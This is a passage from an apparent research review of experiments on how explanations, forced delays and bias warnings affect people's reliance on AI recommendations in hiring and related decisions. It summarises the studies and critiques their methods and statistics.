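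The bars did change how confident people felt. Without them, participants were 0.43 points less confident on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong than when it was right. With the bars, that gap shrank to 0.05, mostly because people became more confident in their decisions about wrongly assessed applicants. Cecil and colleagues suggest that the bars may have helped people detect wrong advice, which made them surer about overriding it. But accuracy on those applicants hardly changed, so the bars may instead have reassured people who were about to make a mistake and might otherwise have rechecked the résumé.

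None of the HR employees in Cecil and colleagues' experiments saw an explanation. The researchers went back to testing students after the second experiment because students and HR employees had performed similarly, and between a quarter and a half of the later participants had some HR experience. These are reasonable grounds for using students to study how often people follow advice, but a recruiter who has read thousands of résumés might still use a heatmap differently from a student.

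### What 410 HR managers thought they understood

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, did test HR professionals but did not ask them to choose an applicant. They recreated a dashboard from a real vendor's advertising. It gave one applicant an A grade and the top rank, despite a much lower skill match than the applicants below, and showed no reason. All 410 managers, who were based in Germany, saw this version first. Each then saw a randomly assigned version that explained the ranking with a list of important features (without weights), a counterfactual or a summary of the ranking criteria.

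For each version, the managers rated qualities such as how trustworthy, comprehensible and useful it was. They also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual statements about it, including one on whether the person in second place had more suitable skills. Someone guessing would get about 1.7 of the five right on average. Kalff and Simbeck split the managers by self-rated AI literacy, which included how well they could explain machine learning.

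The last three columns show the average number of correct answers before and after adding the explanation. An asterisk marks a significant change.

| AI literacy | Change in ratings | Important features | Counterfactual | Ranking criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (91 people) | +0.2 to +0.3, not significant | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.73 → 2.17* |
| Medium (185) | +0.3 to +0.5* | 2.75 → 2.95 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.68 → 2.20* |
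| High (134) | +0.3 to +0.4* | 1.98 → 3.35* | 2.29 → 2.55 | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Managers with medium or high literacy liked every explained version better than the plain one. But in eight of the nine groups, their answers got significantly worse or did not change significantly. The mismatch was clearest with the ranking criteria, where these managers rated the dashboard higher but got more of the facts wrong.

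The one large improvement, among high-literacy managers who saw the important features, is partly due to who happened to be in that group. They scored 1.98 on the plain dashboard, while high-literacy managers in the other two groups scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same dashboard. If they had started at the average of those two groups, they would have gained about 1 correct answer instead of 1.4. That is still a big improvement, so simple feature lists may well help some people read a dashboard.

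The falls are also less certain than they look. Everyone saw the plain version first and no group saw it twice, so tiredness or boredom could have lowered the second score. With nine tests, the two falls among low-literacy managers (both *p* ≈ .03) could be due to chance.

Managers who rated their own AI literacy highly also did worse on the plain dashboard than those who rated it low or medium. Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence, which seems plausible because managers reported what they could explain without having to explain it. Asking for volunteers may therefore be a poor way for an employer to find its most AI-literate recruiters to supervise a tool.

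Designers who follow users' preferences may also choose explanations that users understand less well. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) reports that participants said they preferred graphs but understood text better when tested.

### Real explanations and random ones

Schellingerhout tested whether people use explanations by replacing them with random ones. Thirty people, including ten recruiters, read a CV or vacancy and chose the best match from a list, once with the matching model's explanations and once with random explanations. Their ratings of usefulness, trust and transparency barely changed, and they chose the correct match less often with the real explanations.

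Schellingerhout concludes that participants ignored the arguments and applied their own reasoning, and that a vague random explanation interfered less with that reasoning. Participants often agreed with the model for completely different reasons from those on the screen. The text also described weights of 0.7 and 0.2 as "moderately high" and "fairly low", a difference people easily skimmed past.

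With 30 participants, the fall in correct choices may be due to chance. The correct answers are also debatable, since recruiters often label such data and an experienced participant might reasonably disagree with their labels. The ratings are more informative. If people rate nonsense almost as highly as a real explanation, a vendor's survey showing that recruiters like its explanations is poor evidence that the explanations are good.

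### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

Unlike the experiments above, *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested participants who had information that the tool lacked. The 752 online participants acted as hiring managers, and about 61% had some hiring experience. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and "personality fit", which stood for what an employer learns by meeting someone. A formula that weighted education by 1, experience by 1.2 and fit by 1.5 determined who should be hired.

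The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked from education, experience and ten past hiring decisions, and didn't have the fit scores. For the first 20 candidates, participants had the same information as the AI. For the next 20, they also saw the fit score, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. Chen and colleagues had set the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the fit score and less accurate than people with it.

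Participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision and got no feedback between candidates. A random third saw no reasoning, only a spinner with a message that the AI was thinking. Another third saw one reason, and the rest saw three.

| | No reasoning | One reason | Three reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions matching the AI, without the fit score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
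| Final decisions matching the AI, with the fit score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy once people had the fit score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People who saw reasoning agreed with the AI more, and the gap was larger when they had the fit score and more grounds to disagree. Showing one reason raised agreement about as much as showing three. Both groups that saw reasoning gained significantly less accuracy from the fit score than the group that saw none (*p* = .042 for one reason and .002 for three).

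These effects are small. An extra 4 points of agreement is less than one decision in 20, and the smaller gain in accuracy is about half a correct decision. Participants in every group still used what they knew, so "crowds out" is a strong phrase. The gain was also smaller partly because seeing the reasoning had already modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI was more accurate than the participants. The figures therefore don't show that people who saw reasoning ended up 2 or 3 points less accurate than those who didn't.

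In the first half, people shown three reasons disagreed with the AI in 9.3% of decisions, 18% less often than the group shown no reasoning (11.3%). In the second half, they disagreed in 18.3% of decisions, 19% less often than the other group (22.7%). The reasons therefore reduced disagreement by about the same proportion whether or not people had information that justified disagreeing. The confident badge in the hypothetical example at the start had the same effect.

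### Reasons with the doubts removed

The model's original reasoning was too long to read, so the researchers instead showed Chen's participants three reasons supporting the final decision, which they had instructed a language model to write. For the one-reason version, they asked for a clear and unambiguous decision and ruled out phrases like "difficult to decide". These instructions could easily have removed any uncertainty expressed in the original. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a tidy argument for the recommendation, and a display that kept the uncertainty might have a different effect. Many hiring tools produce short justifications of a rating, so the tidy version may be more realistic.

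One of the paper's examples shows how such an argument can be accurate but misleading. The candidate scored 1 for education and 3 for experience, and the AI recommended not hiring. Its only reason was that the company had once rejected someone with the same experience score and a much higher education score of 4. Participants could confirm this in the ten past decisions. But the company had also hired someone with a 4 for education and only a 2 for experience, and rejected someone with a 4 for both. Education and experience alone can't explain these decisions, which probably also depended on the missing fit scores. Participants who checked the AI's reason would have found it correct, but that wouldn't have helped them decide whether to hire the candidate.

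### What each design could detect

| Study | Who saw explanations | Had information the tool lacked | Researchers measured decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cecil and colleagues | Students | No | Yes |
| Kalff and Simbeck | HR managers | No | No |
| Schellingerhout | Recruiters, job seekers and company representatives, ten of each | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Online participants | Yes, for half of the candidates | Yes |

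Only Schellingerhout's ten recruiters were professionals who also made decisions in the study. How well Kalff and Simbeck's managers understood the dashboard doesn't show whether they would have rejected a wrong recommendation. They might have misread it but still caught the error, for instance by opening the CV, or understood it and followed the wrong ranking anyway.

The two larger decision experiments also tested different uses of an explanation. In Cecil's experiment, participants could catch every mistake by comparing the résumé with the criteria, so an explanation could only save them effort or direct their attention. In Chen's, the AI's reasons could never mention the fact that mattered most. Participants also knew from the start exactly what the AI was missing, which was the same for every candidate, so the reasons could not reveal any new gap.

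Recruiters often have relevant information that the tool lacks, a situation neither experiment covers. For example, a hiring manager may have said on the phone that a degree is optional for the job. A "reject" with no explanation gives the recruiter no reason to think of that conversation. If the tool shows "no degree" as the main reason, the recruiter can see that the recommendation depends on a requirement the manager would waive. An explanation would be most useful in this situation, provided it names the factor that actually drove the recommendation.

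*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that an interface can make unsupported reasons look authoritative. It calls for experiments that compare people working alone, people who see only a prediction, and people who see a prediction with reasons linked to evidence. It also recommends measuring whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups of applicants than for others. None of the four studies in the table measured this, and a small average effect could hide a large one for applicants whose experience is hard to fit into a list of factors.

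## Why do explanations often leave decisions unchanged, and what works better?

Explanations often leave decisions unchanged because checking them takes about as much work as judging the case from scratch. This is probably the best available account, but it doesn't cover every result. Some explanations persuade people whether or not the advice is right, and people sometimes avoid explanations that could make a decision uncomfortable. Changing the process, for instance by having people decide before they see the advice, can reduce overreliance, but it also tends to make them follow good advice less. Nearly all of this evidence comes from outside hiring.

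### An early test and the pooled results

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the first experiments to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice. Three hundred online workers each made 50 predictions, either about whether someone had a high income or about whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and others saw the prediction with a short if-then rule that explained it. After each case, all the workers learned whether they had been right.

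In the income task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but the explanation made no significant difference (*p* = .28). In the reoffending task, where the AI was right about 69% of the time, the three groups did not differ significantly. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI were more accurate than the AI itself, and 4 of those 14 had explanations.

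A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that people with explained AI advice did better than people working alone, but no better than people who got the advice without an explanation. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and compared each human–AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the pair did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Pairs tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, but better than the person alone when the person was stronger. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference to how the pairs compared.

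That last finding compares experiments that also differed in task, participants and AI, so a display that helps in particular circumstances could go undetected. The meta-analysis also sets a high bar by comparing each human-AI pair with whichever of the two is more accurate alone. In the hundred yes/no decisions at the start, the confident badge raised joint accuracy from 75% to 78%, but the tool alone scored 80%, so the pair would count as a loss with or without the badge. It would count as a gain only with the discerning display, which brought joint accuracy to 84%.

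### Does an explanation persuade just by being there?

If explanations simply make advice more convincing, they should help when the advice is right and harm when it is wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, report this pattern from an experiment in which 257 medical students worked through 15 diagnostic cases. The two effects partly cancel out, so an explanation can strongly influence people and still leave their average accuracy almost unchanged.

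*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a study by Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals, a task closer to screening applicants. The results suggest that explained recommendations can lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone. Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment is consistent with this, since showing reasons reduced disagreement by about the same proportion whether or not people had grounds to disagree.

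But explanations don't always persuade. Alufaisan and colleagues found no sign that people followed the AI more often when they saw its rule, and the heatmaps and criterion bars in the Regensburg experiments had no consistent effect on how often people accepted wrong advice. The form of the explanation may matter, since Chen's participants read a tidy argument for the recommendation rather than an if-then rule or a coloured bar. This is only a guess, because nobody seems to have directly compared arguments with rules or bars on a hiring task.

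### When is an explanation worth checking?

People may also ignore an explanation for the sensible reason that reading it saves them too little effort. Suppose a recruiter uses a tool that is right 80% of the time, and loses the equivalent of 10 minutes by acting on a wrong recommendation. A recruiter who follows the tool without checking then loses an average of 2 minutes per applicant (20% of 10), so checking is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that.

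| Time to check without an explanation | Time to check with one | What the recruiter does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | Checks either way |
| 5 minutes | 4 minutes | Follows the tool either way |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | Follows the tool without the explanation, checks with it |

The explanation reduces overreliance only in the last row. In the first row, it saves time but doesn't help people catch more mistakes. If the tool were right 95% of the time, the limit would fall to 30 seconds, and even the last row's explanation would no longer be worth reading. As in Dell'Acqua's model, people have less reason to check a better tool.

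*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this reasoning in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually 80% accurate. Some saw only the exit the AI suggested. Others also saw its path highlighted, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

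In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path didn't clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and seems to have improved accuracy. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help at any size. They contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace the route themselves. The directions didn't increase overreliance either, which counts against the idea that any explanation makes people more likely to accept the AI's answer.

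Making mistakes easier to see helped further. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, participants accepted none of the wrong exits, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In the last experiment, where participants could give up some of their pay to get an explanation, they were willing to give up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted path than for the written directions.

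These results support the account, but mazes suit it unusually well. Anyone who follows the path can tell for certain whether it works, and Vasconcelos and colleagues paired every wrong answer with a visibly broken path. The account is also hard to refute. The researchers had predicted a benefit in medium-sized mazes, and when they didn't find one, they suggested that those mazes weren't hard enough. Researchers could dismiss almost any explanation's failure in the same way unless they measure beforehand how much effort checking takes.

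Pay may not always have an effect either. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. A small prize that most people won't win is a much weaker incentive than 50 cents for each correct answer, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

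The criterion bars in the hiring experiments show why the effort of checking matters to recruiters. When a bar shows payroll experience at 100%, the recruiter can see the tool's conclusion but still has to find the experience in the résumé to check it. Finding it is most of the work of judging that criterion without the tool.

### Can the recruiter verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the AI's answer. Their paper, *In Search of Verifiability*, lists 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five, the explanation made the answer verifiable, for example by quoting a passage that settled a factual question. In all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when the AI's answer came with a confidence score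 instead of an explanation.

The split is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Verification also may not need to be complete. They expect that a path covering 90% of a maze would still help because it would leave so little to check. The written directions in Vasconcelos's mazes could be verified completely and still didn't help, so both accounts are needed. An explanation has to make checking both possible and easy.

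Fok gives two reasons why lists of important features rarely do this. A tool can be wrong for a plausible reason, as when it rejects someone for lacking a degree that the job doesn't need. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a reader who notices this may reject a correct recommendation.

Another of Fok's examples, finding the nearest of three exits in a maze, has a parallel in hiring. A highlighted path to one exit proves that it can be reached, but the reader needs the shortest path to each exit to know whether it is the nearest. Similarly, an explanation of why one applicant suits a job can't show that this applicant should rank above the next. A recruiter checking an applicant's place on a shortlist needs comparable evidence on the applicants ranked just above and below.

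Explanations that quote the résumé, like those in Workday's recent update, come closer to Fok's standard. With a quoted line about three years of payroll work, a recruiter can confirm within seconds that an applicant has payroll experience. But if the tool reports no payroll experience, there is no line to quote, and the recruiter has to read the whole résumé to be sure. Quotations may therefore protect employers from advancing unqualified people better than they protect qualified applicants from rejection.

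People need to know what to look for, even when the evidence is on the screen. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* could always see the original table beside the AI's figure. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a number from the wrong year or category. When the error broke a rule for what counted as a valid figure, they caught only 31%, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A recruiter who doesn't know the occupation could have the same trouble deciding whether "accounts support" counts as payroll experience.

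Much of what employers want to know can't be verified when they decide, so no explanation can prove that an applicant will do well or stay for two years. This also creates a problem for the definition of appropriate reliance. A recruiter who hires two recommended applicants with identical files may have followed one right and one wrong recommendation, despite treating both the same way. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate when the tool was expected to do better than the person, given what was known at the time. This standard is fairer to the recruiter, but few employers know how accurate either their recruiters or their tools are on a given kind of applicant.

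### Puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2026 paper, reports three experiments with university students in which explanations failed on one task and worked on another. In the first, 27 students solved puzzles by finding the missing panel in a visual pattern. For each puzzle, they chose an answer alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. They could change their answer at each stage, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

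| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, students were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation, so it didn't help them catch mistakes.

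The rise in confidence is small, and some of it could have come from having another chance to think. Every student went through the same three stages, so there was no comparison group that got a third look without an explanation. With 27 people, the study could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

The students' initial confidence was more clearly related to what they did. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if their confidence had been 1, and only 36% of the time if it had been 5. This is sensible if people know when they are likely to be right, but if they don't, a display that raises their confidence could make them harder to correct.

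In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, another 80 students, split into four groups of 20, answered ten logic questions from the American law-school admission test. They had help from an AI that was right on six of the questions.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
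|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved the results in both the second and third columns, so these students got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also did better than the AI's 60%, but still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

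The groups were small, and nobody answered the questions without AI, so the students might have done as well alone. The paper also gives the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for correcting mistakes, and one is presumably a copying error.

If the result holds up, it may be because readers could verify the explanations. Everything needed to answer a logic question is in the text, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against it. With the visual puzzles, students had to translate sentences back into shapes. But Fok and Weld, based on an earlier study, had listed written explanations of logic questions among those that don't allow verification. Whether readers can verify an answer may depend on both the task and how well the explanation is written.

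Screening résumés involves both kinds of work. Checking whether a candidate has the required licence resembles a logic question, because the answer is in the text, but the text doesn't settle whether the candidate would do well in the job.

### Choosing not to know

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) shows that people may prefer not to see an explanation, though the accounts so far assume they would use a good one if they had it. The study recruited 2,512 participants online, according to *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). They acted as loan officers for a private American lender and made decisions about real $10,000 loans. They compared two unemployed borrowers, one with a less than 10% chance of defaulting according to an AI and the other with a more than 90% chance. They could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation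 of it.

Chan randomly assigned some participants a fixed $0.50 bonus and others a $1.00 bonus paid only if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

About half of the participants declined to see why a borrower was rated risky, though published summaries differ on the exact share. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that roughly 80% chose to see the risk scores but only about 45% chose to see explanations, which would mean that about 55% declined. Altiorem gives the 8.8-point difference between the two pay schemes as a 19.5% increase, which implies that about 45% declined when pay was fixed and 54% when it depended on repayment.

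Participants seem to have been avoiding evidence of discrimination in particular. When Chan hid the borrowers' demographic details or presented the explanation as purely financial, the effect of pay on avoidance faded. People who learned that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers were more likely to override it. Judging by Altiorem's figures, the share who moved towards treating the two borrowers equally rose from about 18% to 26%. So an explanation can change decisions, but here it led people to give up expected profit for fairness, which would count as a failure in a study that measured only accuracy.

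People who avoided the explanation were still blamed. Other participants could reduce the earnings of those who had accepted a biased recommendation to get a bonus, and they imposed 51% higher penalties on those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the recommendation.

A second experiment found a more innocent reason for skipping explanations: people can fail to see how useful one would be. An AI had rated a loan as high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants could discount the rating if it was based on the gap. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%.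 It rose by 23.7% only after a short tutorial explained this reasoning.

Recruiters face the same situation whenever they know the reason for a gap in an applicant's résumé and the tool lacks that information. They may feel they already understand the case and never open the explanation, even though this is when it would help them decide whether to trust the recommendation.

Avoiding explanations can't be why decisions stayed the same in experiments that showed everyone the explanation. Avoidance could matter more at work, where recruiters often have to click to see the reasons for a rating. A recruiter whose manager cares mainly about filling vacancies quickly has some motive not to click. But Chan's participants were making decisions about loans, and there seems to be no comparable experiment with recruiters.

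### Deciding first, waiting and asking

If people don't check advice because following it is easier, an employer can make following it harder. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to find lower-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in pictured meals. One version of the AI made people decide before they saw its advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. As a group, these versions reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation.

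However, participants disliked the forcing steps and gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of the experiment, the steps also made people follow correct advice less.

A forced delay could have the opposite effect to the badge in the example of a hundred yes/no calls. Suppose that when the recruiter and the tool disagree, the delay reduces how often the recruiter follows the tool from 80% to 65%, whether the tool is right or wrong. Correct switches fall from 16 to 13 and incorrect switches from 8 to 6.5, so joint accuracy drops from 78% to 76.5%. An employer that measures only overreliance would see fewer incorrect switches and think the delay had worked.

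Fogliato and colleagues found similar evidence among professionals in *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right, and found it less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer may have made them more attached to it.

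Having recruiters decide before they see the AI's rating still has one clear advantage, because it shows the employer what they would have done without the tool. Laboratory studies usually work this way, whereas most hiring software shows the rating first. If deciding first makes people more independent, these studies may underestimate how much recruiters depend on the tools.

The main drawback of having recruiters judge applications before they see the ratings is the time it takes. At 30 seconds each, 300 applications would take a recruiter two and a half hours, which would remove much of the reason for buying the tool. An employer could instead hide the rating only for a random sample of applicants, or for those near the cut-off, but there is little evidence yet for either option.

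### Advice that leaves something out

Another approach is to tell people less. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes an experiment in which an AI either told players of a game what to do or only signalled that a decision deserved careful thought. Both helped, and direct advice improved the immediate decision more, but the signals also improved the moves that followed. For a recruiter, such a signal might read "look closely at this applicant's work history", without a score or recommendation.

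Partial information can also mean broad categories instead of precise figures. Hoong and co-authors studied loan officers and found that they made decisions in considerably different ways. They propose showing less detailed AI information and adjusting the amount to each officer, and they report that this can improve outcomes further as data on past decisions build up. To do this for recruiters, an employer would need a long record of each recruiter's decisions and how they turned out, which few employers have.

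A third possibility is to divide the cases between the AI and the person. On the visual puzzles in the staged study, accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever it was much more probable than the runner-up, and the student's answer had stood otherwise. Accuracy was 60.5% when students saw the probabilities and decided everything themselves. The 69.5% figure was calculated from answers already collected, so the approach needs testing on new people. It would also mean that nobody reviewed the AI's confident recommendations, including the wrong ones.

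### Where the extra effort falls

A forcing step can backfire if it makes only overriding harder. In *Bias in the Loop*, having to type in each correction made participants miss more errors but also make fewer needless changes, so their accuracy was almost unchanged. Requiring recruiters to give a written reason for overriding the tool, but not for following it, may have the same effect. Asking for a reason in both cases, or in a random sample of both, would at least not favour either choice.

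Who reviews the recommendations may matter more than any of these steps. In *Bias in the Loop*, attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. People with less favourable attitudes were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. This link between attitude and accuracy is a correlation. With a very accurate tool, a sceptical recruiter might well do worse than a trusting one.

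The table sets out what researchers have found and whether anyone has tried it in hiring.

| Change | Effect on decisions | Main cost | Tested in hiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the advice | People follow both right and wrong advice less | Time, and more underreliance | Chen and colleagues had everyone do this, so its effect is unknown |
| Wait for advice or ask for it | Less overreliance, but also less use of right advice | Delay and annoyance | No known experiment |
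| Show explanations only on request | People may skip the ones that matter | Missed bias | Common in products, but no known experiment |
| Signal that a case needs thought | Better decisions, though less than with direct advice | Smaller immediate gain | No known experiment |
| Give less detailed information | May improve loan decisions | Records of each person's past decisions | No known experiment |
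| Require extra work to override | Fewer needless changes, more missed errors | More overreliance | No known experiment |

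## Do bias warnings lead to fairer selections?

A warning is easier to add than a forced delay or a second judgement, because it takes only a sentence on the screen. In hiring experiments, warnings have made people check applicants somewhat more, but have not clearly led them to choose better ones. It is less clear whether warnings make selections fairer, because the main hiring test of warnings didn't measure fairness. Outside hiring, signs that a tool is biased have led people to override it more often, whether or not its recommendation was right.

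### Four messages

Employers can warn about bias in the tool or in the recruiter, or they can give a more general message about errors or about responsibility. To work, each of these two general messages would have to change a different part of the decision.

| Message | What the recruiter would have to do |
|---|---|
| "This tool can make mistakes" | Check more recommendations, look in the right place and recognise a mistake |
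| "This tool may be biased against older applicants" | Find the older applicants it underrated and leave the other ratings alone |
| "You may be biased" | Notice a prejudice in their own judgement and correct for it by the right amount |
| "You are responsible for this decision" | Make more effort, with no hint about where |

A warning that the tool is biased gives recruiters a reason to rely on the tool less, while a warning about their own bias gives them a reason to rely on it more, at least if the tool is fairer than they are.

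### Equal selection rates and worse decisions

Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply for payroll jobs, and 40 in each group are suitable. The tool recommends interviewing 45 younger applicants, 37 of them suitable, and 30 older applicants, 26 of them suitable. It therefore rejects 14 suitable older applicants but only 3 suitable younger ones.

The employer adds a notice that the tool may be biased against older applicants. Recruiters respond by interviewing 15 of the 70 older applicants the tool rejected. One in five of those 70 is suitable, so if recruiters choose no better than chance, they add 3 suitable people and 12 unsuitable ones. If they are good at spotting applicants the tool underrated, they might add 11 suitable people and 4 unsuitable ones.

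| | No overrides | Blind overrides | Discerning overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants interviewed (of 100) | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Older applicants interviewed (of 100) | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Suitable older applicants interviewed (of 40) | 26 | 29 | 37 |
| Unsuitable older applicants interviewed (of 60) | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 171 | 162 | 178 |

Either way, both groups end up with a 45% selection rate, so an employer that tracks only selection rates would think the warning had worked. But with blind overrides, recruiters make nine fewer correct decisions than the tool would have made alone. A suitable older applicant also still has only a 73% chance of an interview, compared with 93% for a suitable younger one.

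Recruiters correct bias when they reverse the recommendations that the bias made wrong. They can produce the same selection rates by overriding more often without targeting those errors. An employer might still accept these blind overrides if it considers missing a suitable person more than four times as bad as an unnecessary interview, since recruiters gain 3 suitable people for 12 unnecessary interviews.

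### One file at a time

A recruiter who opens a rejected older applicant's file may correct that one mistake, but the bias is visible only across many files. After 20 applicants from each group, the recruiter would on average have seen the tool recommend 9 younger people and 6 older ones. A tool that treated both groups equally would still produce a gap of three or more about 40% of the time. The recruiter would need to count about 160 applicants from each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the real gap at the usual significance level.

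The recruiter would therefore struggle to act on a general warning about group bias. Someone who has the totals can see the gap between groups, but would still have to rule out a difference in qualifications. Even a specific warning may do little. In the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals who knew that their model used gender and nationality followed it as often as others followed the fair model.

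### Warning people that a dashboard can err

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested the messages about errors and responsibility in a hiring task. Their 93 participants were mostly psychology students, and ten had some experience in human resources. Each used a mock AI dashboard to choose the best five of ten applicants for two jobs, head of marketing and manager of a psychosocial facility. They had up to ten minutes for each job.

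The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". The opening screen showed only the ratings and a few keywords, so participants had to open the applicants' pages to find the errors.

All participants read basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Another read that European data-protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later have to answer questions about their reasoning. Within each group, some participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

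| Average per person | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

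The error warning made people check more on some measures. For the first job, they opened significantly more detailed pages than the group with basic instructions. For the second, the significant increase was in reading transcripts of applicants' chatbot conversations about their personality. The planted errors were visible on the applicants' profile pages, so some of the extra checking was not where the errors were.

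Neither message significantly changed how many suitable applicants people chose. But participants given basic instructions already got more than four out of five right, which left little room for improvement. Each group also had only about 30 people. For the first job, a rough 95% interval for the effect of the error warning runs from 0.1 fewer correct choices to 0.7 more.

There may also be a small benefit. For the first job, people who opened a larger number of detailed pages chose better applicants (*r* = 0.49). If opening the pages caused the better choices, the seven extra pages would add about a quarter of a correct choice, close to the observed difference of 0.29. But the second job shows no such gain, and conscientious people may simply check more and choose better.

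People who read the error warning rated their own decisions more highly, although they had not clearly chosen better. The rating partly reflects effort, because one of its four questions asked whether they had considered all the information. The paper's abstract recommends error warnings and less aggregated data to "enhance decision quality", which is a stronger claim than the results support. The warning improved only the self-ratings, and splitting the matching score into three ratings improved neither the self-ratings nor the choices.

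Letting recruiters see the tool make errors may work better than having them read about errors. Kupfer and colleagues cite process-control experiments in which people who had seen a system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. A recruiter who has watched the tool miss a "Magister" knows what kind of mistake to look for, which they couldn't learn from reading that "errors might occur".

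The "Magister" error also shows how an ordinary mistake can become a bias. In Austria, where the researchers work, the Magister is an older title that the master's degree has largely replaced, so a dashboard that doesn't recognise it would mostly mark down older applicants.

### Feeling responsible and checking no more

In *Check the box!*, participants who read the responsibility message agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for basic instructions). But the study's records show no significant increase in how much they checked.

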